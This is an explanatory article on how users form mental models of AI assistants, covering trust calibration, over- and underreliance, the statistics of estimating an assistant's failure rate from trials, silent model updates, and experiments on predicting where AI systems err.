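# Users' mental models of AI assistants: how people learn what a system can do and when to trust it

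## Mental models, trust and calibration

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, that answers or carries out requests made in ordinary language. Its users have working beliefs about what it can do, how it behaves and where it fails, which psychologists call a mental model. People rely on these beliefs to decide what to ask for and what to check. It is still an open question whether they need long use or training to get them right.

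Suppose an office manager has a year of expense claims in a spreadsheet and wants a total for each department and a list of claims that someone filed twice. She has to decide whether to spend an afternoon on the job or give it to an assistant that will answer in a minute, and then whether to check the results. The assistant adds up columns correctly but misses duplicates when a claimant's name is spelled two ways. If she knows this, she will accept the totals and check the list of duplicates herself. If she thinks that chatbots are bad at sums, she will add up the columns again unnecessarily and may well accept the faulty list.

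### What a mental model is

The standard account of mental models comes from *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a 1983 chapter by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. Norman distinguishes the machine itself from the conceptual model held by designers and teachers, which should be accurate and complete, and from the user's mental model, which only has to work. Users "run" the mental model in their heads to predict what the machine will do. After watching people with calculators, text editors, cameras and aircraft, Norman concluded that these models are incomplete and that people are poor at running them. The models are also unstable, since people forget the details of a system they have not used for a while. People mix up similar devices, keep habits that they themselves call superstitious, and press extra buttons to avoid extra thinking.

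Norman asked people to think aloud while they solved arithmetic problems on one of three types of calculator. Only one type needed clearing before a new problem, but people cleared all of them, often pressing the button several times ("you never know"). In the middle of a problem, they were reluctant to press it for fear of erasing too much. Norman thinks the repeated clearing is quite sensible, because one rule then works for every calculator and takes only an extra keystroke.

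These users were reasonably experienced, but they still could not say for certain what the CLEAR button cleared. Norman says that users keep changing their model until it gives workable results, which can happen long before the model is accurate. He also says that their beliefs come from instruction and inference as well as observation. The concept of a mental model therefore does not imply that long use is either necessary or sufficient for an accurate one.

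Users have formed similar habits with language models. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people who knew other assistants try the version of Copilot built into Microsoft's Edge browser. Some wrote long prompts because they believed a more detailed question gets a more detailed answer, while others kept prompts short because they believed details get lost in long ones. When Copilot did not return what they wanted, participants frequently blamed their own wording. Users who do this may learn something about prompts, but they probably learn little about what the assistant cannot do.

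### Knowing how it works and knowing what it can do

Researchers distinguish a structural model, which is a user's understanding of how a system works, from a functional model, which is an understanding of what it does and how to operate it. According to *Mental models*, a set of UC Irvine course notes, functional models are good enough for everyday use, while structural models help when something breaks down but are hard to learn from use alone. Even a good functional model can leave out what a user most needs to know, as when an office manager knows every menu but not when the system's answers are wrong.

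Many people can describe how an AI assistant works but get little help from the description. For *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 regular users of chatbots and watched them search. Many correctly explained that a model trained on a large body of text takes a question and generates a reply, but few could use that explanation to account for a particular answer. One participant first said that the system calculates the probability of the next word, then said that it finds resources in a database and assembles a response from them.

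Learning more about how a system works may even do harm. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) gave 48 people a writing assistant and planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. Half the participants saw a video on how to use the tool, and the other half saw a longer one that also explained how it worked. The second group understood the system better, but they accepted more faulty suggestions per word and produced letters with more errors. The study is small, and the analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, so it is weak evidence that explanations backfire. It does count against the assumption that people who understand how a system works will judge its output well.

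People can also learn when a system errs without knowing how it works. In a game that Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) designed for *Beyond Accuracy*, a player worked out that a simulated adviser went wrong on small circles. For someone who has to accept or reject advice, "when does the system err?" is a more useful question than "how does it work?", and Bansal and colleagues formulate it precisely.

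### The error boundary

Write *x* for an input and *h(x)* for the system's answer to it. The error boundary is a function *f* that gives "true" where the answer is correct and "false" where it is not:

*f* : (*x*, *h(x)*) → {true, false}

The user's mental model is another function, *m*, which gives "true" for the inputs that the user trusts the system to get right:

*m* : *x′* → {true, false}

The prime on the *x* marks the input as the user sees it, which may differ from the input the machine receives. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows that a patient does not take the prescribed medicine, when the electronic record lacks this fact. The system, in turn, may have more recent test results than the doctor. In such a case *m* cannot match *f* exactly, however long the doctor practises, because the two functions take different inputs.

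A good mental model, in this narrow sense, is an *m* that agrees with *f* on the inputs that actually come up. It can disagree in two ways:

| | The assistant's answer is right (*f* = true) | The assistant's answer is wrong (*f* = false) |
|---|---|---|
| **The user expects it to be right (*m* = true)** | The user accepts a correct answer | Overreliance: the user accepts a wrong answer |
| **The user expects it to be wrong (*m* = false)** | Underreliance: the user rejects a correct answer, or never asks for it | The user rejects a wrong answer, or does the job by hand |

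Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong. Underreliance means refusing output that would have been right, or never requesting it. The requests that nobody makes are easy to overlook, since they leave no trace. If the office manager believes that assistants cannot add, she never asks for the totals and never sees that they would have been correct, so nothing happens to change her mind. (Her doubt is not far-fetched: some of the regular users whom Degachi and colleagues interviewed thought chatbots unsuitable for tasks that rely on mathematical reasoning.)

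The table is a simplification, since people sometimes check only part of an answer, or accept it and then edit it. An assistant may also answer the same request correctly one time and wrongly the next. The user then needs something more like a probability than a true or false for each request, and Bansal and colleagues allow *m* to take either form. It is easier to learn *f* when it follows a single simple rule than when errors are scattered over many features of the task.

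### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later research draws on, separates trust from reliance, though "trust" can mean either in everyday speech. Trust is an attitude, the user's expectation that the system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an answer or delegating a job. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow.

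People's use of an assistant often doesn't match their trust in it, because circumstances also affect use. A manager may distrust the assistant's list of duplicates but send it on anyway because the workday is ending. She may also trust the assistant completely but do a small sum herself because uploading the file is a bother. Lee and See list workload, the operator's self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation among the factors that affect whether trust leads to use. They also describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that gives researchers reason not to infer use from trust, or trust from use. Contrary to what a questionnaire about attitudes would suggest, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught more of its failures when its reliability stayed constant (53.4%) than people who scored low (18.7%).

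People relied too much or too little on automation before chatbots existed. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground, and paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. They call these failures "misuse" and "disuse", which correspond roughly to overreliance and underreliance. The term "overreliance" describes the outcome of a case and doesn't imply that the user was careless. If an assistant is right 99 times in 100 and its mistakes do little harm, accepting every answer is a reasonable policy, even though it will occasionally lead to overreliance.

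Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which trust can be based: performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). People infer one from another, so someone who understands the process may use it to estimate performance. One possible explanation for what Rismani and colleagues found is that participants who had learned how the writing assistant produced its suggestions inferred that the suggestions were better than they were.

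### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between a user's trust in a system and the system's reliability on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They add two properties to calibration because trust can match capability at one point and nowhere else.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the assistant succeeds on 40% of one kind of job and 99% of another, but the manager's confidence rises only from 70% to 75%. Her trust has poor resolution because it rises far less than the assistant's success rate. All-or-nothing judgments also have poor resolution, and Seymour and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that people tend to decide that a language model either can or cannot do something.

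Specificity is how much a person's trust varies with the task, the time and the circumstances. If the manager's trust has high functional specificity, she has one level of trust in the assistant's sums and another in its search for duplicates. If functional specificity is low, she has a single level of trust in the assistant as a whole. With high temporal specificity, her trust changes when a new version arrives or when the file is ten times longer than usual. High functional specificity does not seem to come naturally. Seymour and colleagues cite experimental work in which people viewed AI agents as one unified intelligence even after seeing evidence against it.

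Knowing the assistant's overall accuracy does not make up for any of this. Suppose the manager gives it 100 jobs, and it does 80 perfectly but botches the other 20, which are all of one kind. She correctly believes that it is right 80% of the time. But if she applies that figure to each job, she will trust the assistant too little on the 80 and too much on the 20.

The stakes in the game that Bansal and colleagues ran put a price on the mistake. Accepting a right answer earned a player 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and declining the advice earned nothing. With those payoffs the manager's 100 jobs come out as follows:

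- If she accepts everything, she gains 80 × 4 = 320 cents and loses 20 × 16 = 320, so she ends with nothing.
- If she knows which 20 jobs the assistant botches and does those herself, she keeps the whole 320 cents.
- If she expects 20 failures but looks for them in the wrong place, she redoes 20 good answers and accepts all 20 bad ones. She gains 60 × 4 = 240 cents, loses 320, and finishes 80 cents down.

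In the last case she would have done better not to use the assistant at all, even though her belief about its overall accuracy is true and the same in all three cases. A correct accuracy figure from the manufacturer would not have helped her, because she needed to know where the errors were.

### Explicit invocation and proactive assistance

So far the manager has had to think of the assistant before it could do anything for her. That is explicit invocation, a design in which the assistant acts only when the user calls it. The Copilot sidebar in Edge worked this way for the people whom Seymour and colleagues studied: they typed a request, and Copilot answered. The arrangement puts a burden on the mental model, as an OpenAI executive has acknowledged. With chat, writes Fidji Simo, in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, users still have to give specific instructions and understand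 what AI is able to do. (Simo was making the case for the alternative, which OpenAI sells.)

The alternative is proactive assistance, in which the assistant infers a need and offers help or acts without being asked. OpenAI's Dots is a current example. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that it can review a user's connected apps and run checks between conversations, with read-only access. OpenAI launched it for Pro subscribers in September 2026 and extended it to ChatGPT Plus on 2 December. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up* that the feature needed a lot of computing power, and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use it.

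Proactive assistance sometimes relieves the manager of one of her two decisions. She does not have to suspect that an assistant could find duplicate claims, because it may list them without being asked. She still has to decide whether to believe the list, now for a job she did not choose to delegate.

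## How many trials it takes to know a system's reliability

The manager could decide whether to believe the list of duplicates by keeping score. Each time the assistant produces a list, she goes through the file herself and notes whether the list was right. If she starts with no other information, she needs many of these checks, which is the theoretical reason to think an accurate mental model takes many encounters. Only requests whose answers the user has checked against the truth count as trials here.

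### Rare failures

Suppose she has checked *n* lists and found no mistake. If the assistant fails on a proportion *p* of lists, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would give such a run a chance of less than 5%. The highest failure rate that she cannot rule out is therefore the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). There is a handy approximation. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

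If an assistant produces 20 perfect lists in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139). The rule of three, which approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials, gives 15%. After 100 perfect lists the limit is about 3%. It takes about 300 to bring the limit down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting keyhole operations without a death or serious complication. They applied it to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. The rule gives a one-sided limit. For a two-sided interval,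 a University of York statistics page replaces 0.05 with 0.025, which raises the limit after 100 perfect trials to 3.6%.

### Telling close rates apart

Most users do see failures, and then they want to know how common the failures are. Say the manager wants to find out whether the assistant gets 95% of lists right or only 90%. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute, gives a formula that factories use for defective products. Write *p*₀ for the failure rate she wants to rule out (0.10), *p*₁ for the true rate (0.05) and δ for the difference between them:

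*N* ≥ [ (*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / δ ]²

Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference where none exists to 5%, in a two-sided test. Setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist. With her numbers:

*N* ≥ [ (1.96 × 0.300 + 0.84 × 0.218) / 0.05 ]² ≈ 238

So she needs about 240 trials. A correction for small samples adds 20, and if she starts from 95% and wants to detect a fall to 90%, the formula gives 185. The number of trials depends heavily on how close the two rates are.

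| True reliability | Reliability to rule out | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | about 40 |
| 95% | 90% | about 240 |
| 99% | 98% | about 1,280 |

If she checks one list every working day, 240 trials take more than eleven months, and she learns the system's failure rate only for duplicates. Column totals, letters to claimants and summaries of the travel policy may each have a different failure rate, so she would need another 240 trials for each.

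### Searching for a pattern

A user who knows the assistant's failure rate for duplicates still doesn't know which lists are wrong. The assistant may fail only when a claimant's name has two spellings. Bansal and colleagues describe three properties that affect how hard it is to find such a rule.

Parsimony is the simplicity of the rule that describes when a system errs. An adviser that errs on young patients with low blood pressure has a fairly parsimonious error boundary, because one combination of two features describes it. The boundary is less parsimonious if the adviser also errs on old patients with high blood pressure, because describing it then takes two combinations.

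Stochasticity is the extent to which errors depart from the rule. The boundary is non-stochastic if the adviser errs on every young patient with low blood pressure and on nobody else, and it becomes more stochastic if the adviser gets a tenth of those patients right. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons for stochasticity. A model may get some borderline cases wrong because its own rule is kept simple. It may use features that the user cannot see, so two cases that look identical to her can have different results. The outcome itself may also be partly unpredictable.

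Task dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case. More features mean more rules that could explain the same failures. Take rules of the form "fails when feature A and feature B", where each feature has two possible values. With *d* features there are C(*d*, 2) = *d*(*d* − 1)/2 pairs to choose from, and each pair allows four combinations of values, so the number of candidate rules is

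4 × C(*d*, 2)

Three features give 4 × 3 = 12 rules, and ten features give 4 × 45 = 180. If the assistant may have two such weaknesses at once, ten features allow up to 16,110 pairs of rules.

Even that count assumes that the user has a list of features, and requests in ordinary language don't come with one. A request to summarise a contract has a length, a subject, a language, a file format and a wording, and a user could keep adding properties forever without reaching the one that matters. How hard a task is for people is also a poor guide to whether a system can do it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected questions that are easy for people but that at least one leading model had got wrong. One was how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Several models failed it, though such models were producing new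 mathematics that year.

### What language models add

The same request can succeed on one day and fail on the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 191 tasks, which included web research and simulated customer service. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words. They scored consistency on each task as

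(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An 80% success rate scores only 0.36. Consistency was modest across the board, even for models released in mid-2026, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) considers two further sources of variation besides randomness: instructions that allow more than one reading, and agents that choose a different plan each time.

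Reliability also depends on how a task is worded. Rabanser and colleagues gave each task in five paraphrases and found that some models were much more sensitive than others to slight changes, such as replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan". The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. A single success is therefore weak evidence that a system will succeed the next time it is given what looks to the user like the same task.

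The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent and the probability of failure stays constant, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a page from a statistics textbook. Providers keep updating their models, which can change that probability. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that the name "deepseek-chat", which developers use to call a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, stayed the same for 19 months while ten successive releases ran behind it. That is about one release every two months, or 40 working days, so at one trial a day the manager would complete about 40 trials, far short of 240, before the system changed. Providers can also alter the hidden instructions, the safety filters or the choice of model for each request without changing the name. None of the seven providers in the study that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version its users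 are talking to.

After an update, experience with the old version can do harm. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that users build up their calibration over time, and that their mental model may stay anchored to the old version after an update. The danger remains even if the new version is more accurate, because an update can add errors on cases the system used to get right (Bansal, 2021, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*).

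The payoffs from the game with the simulated adviser (4 cents for accepting a right answer, a loss of 16 for a wrong one) illustrate the cost. If the assistant handles 90 of the manager's 100 jobs correctly, and she knows which ten it gets wrong and does those herself, she earns 90 × 4 = 360 cents. A new version then gets 95 right, but its five failures are all among the 90 jobs she has learned to trust it with. If she carries on as before, she earns 85 × 4 = 340 cents and loses 5 × 16 = 80, which leaves her with 260. That is 100 cents less than she earned with the less accurate version.

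Past experience can also make people ask too little of an assistant. *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development* (Hoefer, 2025) cites research on Siri and Alexa users who learned early that these assistants could do little and did not try more difficult requests after the assistants improved.

Users can seldom tell from their own results that a system has changed. Comparing two versions takes more trials than comparing one version with a fixed standard. To detect a rise from 90% to 95%, the manager would need about 435 trials of each version. Developers can have the same trouble. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider silently changed its infrastructure. That may be right, but the run-to-run variation that Rabanser and colleagues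 measured would look the same.

The same tests suggest that some experience with an older version still applies after an update. Across several versions of Claude, the database and login functions stayed stable, while tasks that required data in a fixed format changed more. How much of a user's experience an update makes obsolete depends on which tasks it affects. The next section covers experiments that measured this loss.

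### Getting by with fewer trials

These counts apply to a user who starts with no information and wants a precise estimate. Often she only needs to know whether to accept the assistant's work, which depends on what she stands to gain or lose. If she gains *g* from a right answer and loses *c* from a wrong one, she comes out ahead on average by accepting answers as long as the failure rate is below *g*/(*g* + *c*). With 4 cents to gain and 16 to lose, the threshold is 20%. Fourteen perfect trials are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below that, since 0.8¹⁴ is 0.044. She also doesn't need the 240 trials it takes to tell 95% reliability from 90%, because she would accept the answers in either case. If a mistake loses her a hundred times what a success gains, the threshold drops to about 1% and she again needs 300 perfect trials. Users therefore need long experience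 when failures are rare and serious, but much less for most everyday requests.

Prior knowledge lowers the count further. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a new contrast agent for X-rays that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. By the rule of three, the risk could be as high as 1.8%. But doctors know that the old agent causes a reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one is unlikely to be many times worse. Winkler and colleagues express this as a 95% chance, before seeing any data on the new agent, that its risk is below 0.75%. Combining that belief with the results from the 167 patients lowers the upper limit from 1.8% to 0.11%.

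They also warn against treating the upper limit as an estimate. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first child to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came to 1.8% using the rule-of-three limit as the false-alarm rate, but 5.3% using their best estimate of that rate. The higher false-alarm rate made the disorder look less likely. Similarly, for a manager who has seen 20 perfect lists, 14% is the highest failure rate she cannot exclude, not the rate she should expect. If she began by thinking every failure rate equally likely, she would estimate a 1 in 22 (4.5%) chance that the next list is wrong.

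A prior belief reduces the number of trials a user needs only if it is roughly true, and users of assistants often base theirs on experience with different systems. Hoefer watched 18 people use a calendar that turned spoken accounts of their day into entries. The system handled long, rambling narratives well, but some people gave it clipped commands, one event at a time. One blamed habits learned from Siri. Another had used Zoom's automatic transcripts and assumed they had to "speak like a computer".

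Generalising from one task to another carries the same risk. If finding duplicates in expense claims is similar to finding them in invoices, trials of one count towards the other and the manager doesn't need another 240. But in the experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people carried expectations over from their most recent task even when they should have judged each new task separately. So someone who has seen an assistant write fluently may also trust its facts.

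A user can also learn from other people's trials. A hundred colleagues who each check three lists have 300 trials between them, provided that they report successes as well as failures. Published evaluations include more trials and sometimes also show where the failures are. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers in their test involved visual perception. A user who reads this can start checking what an assistant reads from pictures before being misled by a mistake. The percentage would not apply to ordinary use, because the test questions were chosen to make models fail.

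A published figure also has to describe the same system the user is using. Abraham and Bucknall checked nine providers for evidence of this. Seven publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names the exact version it evaluated, and none lets outsiders confirm that the version they are using is the one evaluated. Evaluations are therefore a good basis for initial expectations, but a less reliable guide to exactly how often a particular assistant will fail on a particular day.

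A user with perfect memory could narrow down many candidate rules in a few trials, at least when the boundary is clean, meaning that the assistant fails whenever the true rule applies and never otherwise. Of the 180 rules for ten features, the first failure eliminates every rule that does not fit that case, which leaves 45. If the features vary evenly and independently, a second failure leaves 16 on average, a third about 7 and a fourth about 3. Since a rule of this kind covers a quarter of all cases, four failures take only about 16 trials, and the successes in between eliminate more candidates. Real users remember less and will be slower, but adding features does not by itself make the rule too hard to learn.

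Noise is a far bigger obstacle to learning when a system fails. In one version of their game, Bansal and colleagues had the adviser fail on 85% of the cases that the rule covered and on 15% of the rest. If the rule covers a quarter of cases, about a third of all failures fall outside it, and no single case can eliminate a candidate rule. Language models' failures are noisy in this way too, and they occur on tasks for which nobody has a list of features. A user may still find a crude but useful rule, such as "check anything from a picture", but she will struggle to find an exact one by watching for failures.

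Updates mean that a user's knowledge of an assistant needs renewing, but long use is a poor way to renew it, because someone who has used an assistant for two years has spent most of that time with versions that are gone. She needs recent trials, which she can gather quickly if she already has the answers. The manager could give the assistant last year's claims, in which she has already found the duplicates, score a few hundred batches in a day or two, and run a smaller set again when she suspects an update. Few people seem to test an assistant on purpose, though. In Hoefer's study, some participants gave the calendar bogus commands to find its limits, such as moving every event by an hour, but most did not.

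## Experiments on predicting where an AI system will fail

Few users test an assistant on questions whose answers they already know, so researchers have set up such tests for them. Participants see whether a system got a task right, then predict or bet money on which tasks it will get right next. Some experiments show participants only one of the system's answers, and others show them dozens.

### Generalising from one answer

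People who see an assistant solve one problem often form hunches about what else it can solve. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) called the pattern in these hunches the "human generalization function" and measured it in an online survey. Participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw whether a model had answered a different question correctly, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests for language models, on subjects including law, chemistry and keeping track of footballers who swap positions. Each participant judged 15 pairs of questions, typically in about 12 minutes, and the survey collected 18,972 judgments.

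For most pairs picked at random, people kept their original estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used its predictions to choose most of the pairs for the next stage of the survey. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, BERT correctly identified the one that had 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simpler method that used only whether the earlier answer was right. This suggests that people's inferences are regular enough for a program to learn them from the text of the questions.

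Failures seem to affect people's expectations more than successes do. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. It also predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about colours would barely raise people's confidence in a model's chemistry, while a wrong answer would damage it. This is a sensible way to judge a person, since few people who fail at the basics can do advanced work. In a small follow-up survey, participants saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or a language model had given them. They predicted how people would do on other questions more accurately than how models would.

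This habit can make a better model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user of the first model learns its limits and gives it only arithmetic problems. A user of the second concludes that it can do any mathematics and gives it all three kinds of problem. If there are ten problems of each kind, and a right answer earns 4 cents while a wrong one loses 16, the first user earns 10 × 4 = 40 cents. The second earns 20 × 4 = 80 cents but loses 10 × 16 = 160, for a net loss of 80 cents, although her model is at least as good on every question.

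To find out whether real models cause this problem, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4. Nobody chose tasks for these models. Instead, BERT's predictions supplied an estimate of what people would believe after seeing one answer from each. If *b* is the believed chance of a correct answer, and *y* is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score for one question is

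*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

The score rises when a person trusts a right answer or doubts a wrong one. The weight α sets how much doubting a wrong answer counts relative to trusting a right one. It corresponds to a user who hands over a task only when she is at least α/(1 + α) sure of the result, so the threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99. Vafa and colleagues averaged the scores and divided by the highest score possible.

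| Confidence the user requires | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%, where Alpaca scored best. But the gap between them at 99% was only about 0.01, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and GPT-4 still scored best at 95% under a second scoring method.

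When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model's wrong answers, and dividing by the highest possible score removes any credit for giving fewer of them. The result therefore means that people could foresee GPT-4's errors no better than Alpaca's, even though GPT-4 made fewer. It doesn't mean that a careful user would have been better off with Alpaca.

### Judging AI by what people find hard

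Much newer models have replaced all eight models. Later experiments have concentrated on the people, whose habits may have changed less than the models. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect an AI to struggle with what humans find difficult. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. It got 82% right, against 67% for adults recruited online, but it failed about a fifth of the problems regardless of how hard they were for humans.

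Participants who predicted an AI system's results expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. They expected its performance to fall with difficulty about half as steeply as a human's. They also lowered their estimates of its performance more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. For this system, however, failing an easy problem did not indicate worse overall performance than failing a hard one.

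Dreyfuss and Raux then gave 117 people much more evidence. In each of 60 rounds, a participant saw a problem labelled by type, gave it to a human or to the AI, and learned whether that choice had succeeded. Humans succeeded on 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each type. At the end, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each type. The best plan was to give the easy ones to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

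Half the participants used an AI that had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. Of these, 55% chose the best plan and 34% gave everything to the AI. The other half used a plain "black box", and 73% of them chose the best plan while 15% gave everything to the box. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the all-or-nothing choices to people ranking agents by a single ability, which implies that an AI that beats humans at hard problems must also be better at easy ones. Similarly, the earlier *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

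Half of the 60 rounds were hard problems, which left 30 in which to learn that humans succeeded on 78% of easy problems and the AI on 66%. Someone who tried each 15 times on easy problems, then chose whichever did better, would pick the humans only about three times in four. The black-box group did roughly that well, so their mistakes may be mostly bad luck. The other group's extra mistakes are harder to attribute to chance, although with fewer than 60 people in each group, the difference between their 55% and the black-box group's 73% is only just significant. The mistake also made little difference to performance, since giving every problem to the AI yields 13.2 successes in 20 on average, against 14.4 for the best plan.

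Judging AI by human standards can also lead people to underrely on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current and expectant parents some equally useless answers from Dewey, a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some were mistakes a person might make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install one. Others were on a different subject, such as baby food. Participants who saw the stranger mistakes were less likely to ask for a link to Dewey afterwards (39% against 49%), and fewer went on to use it (1.3% against 3.3%). Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, but people who leave after an odd mistake don't see them.

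Easy failures do not always have this effect. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 Americans watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 25 cents after failures on hard diagrams and 23 cents after failures on easy ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, only people who rarely read or watch anything about AI clearly minded easy failures more than hard ones, and only when they had seen five failures.

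Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters both whether a system fails where people expect and how clearly people can see where it fails. Their participants could see this quite clearly, because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and a summary of the results followed. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of the same problem, likewise separates a system's average quality from how easily people can find the tasks it does reliably.

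People's bids also responded only weakly to the tool's error rate. A chance to win 50 cents is worth 45 cents on average if the tool works nine times in ten, and 25 cents if it works half the time. Bids fell only from 27 cents to 21, less than a third of that 20-cent difference. Some participants may have bid low because they disliked the gamble, and others because they had to write their own instructions for the tool at this stage and doubted themselves. Still, the small drop looks like the poor resolution that Lee and See describe, although participants had just seen the tool's exact score.

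### Learning a rule over many rounds

Bansal and colleagues built a game that gave players time to discover a rule for when an AI adviser, called Marvin, was wrong. Objects pass along an assembly line, and Marvin labels each one as defective or not. The player can accept Marvin's label or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. The score appears after every round. The game assigns defects at random, so players cannot learn to spot them and can earn money only by learning when Marvin is wrong.

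Accepting a verdict gains the player 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 if it is wrong, so accepting pays on average only if the player is more than 80% sure of the verdict (0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16). A player who is 75% sure should press the button, even though Marvin is probably right.

Players' choices on average moved closer to the best possible ones as the game went on. Bansal and colleagues trace how one player got there when Marvin failed on every small circle and on nothing else:

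1. She accepted a verdict on a small red circle and lost 16 cents. From then on she overrode Marvin on small red circles.
2. She went on trusting Marvin with small blue circles and lost money on them. At first the losses seemed to confuse her, but in time she learned to override those as well.
3. She then made a wrong choice on a small red circle, the very kind of object she had learned about first.
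4. After that mistake she put the cases together, saw that colour did not matter, and overrode Marvin on small circles of any colour. She made most of her mistakes before round 45, about halfway through, and very few afterwards.

She had enough evidence for the rule well before she found it. If a player knows that the rule combines two features, a failure on a small red circle leaves only three candidates: small and red, small and circular, or red and circular. A failure on a small blue circle then rules out both candidates that involve red. This player instead seems to have stored the two failures as separate exceptions and then forgotten the first. Her difficulty was mainly in remembering and combining the trials. A written list of Marvin's failures would have made this easier, and Bansal and colleagues suggest a scratchpad that would keep such a list for the user.

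Her early rule was too narrow, but Bansal and colleagues point out that a rule can also be too broad. A player who distrusts Marvin on all small objects gives up 4 cents on each small square, while one who distrusts Marvin only on small red circles loses 16 cents on each small blue circle. With these payoffs, it is safer to start with a broad rule and narrow it later than to start with a narrow rule and broaden it, as she did.

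Other versions of the game changed how Marvin failed. Players scored higher when one combination of features described all the failures (say, red squares) than when two did (red squares and small circles). Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose. For a given number of features, though, scores rose when a rule had more conditions, which made the failures more specific (small red circles rather than all small circles).

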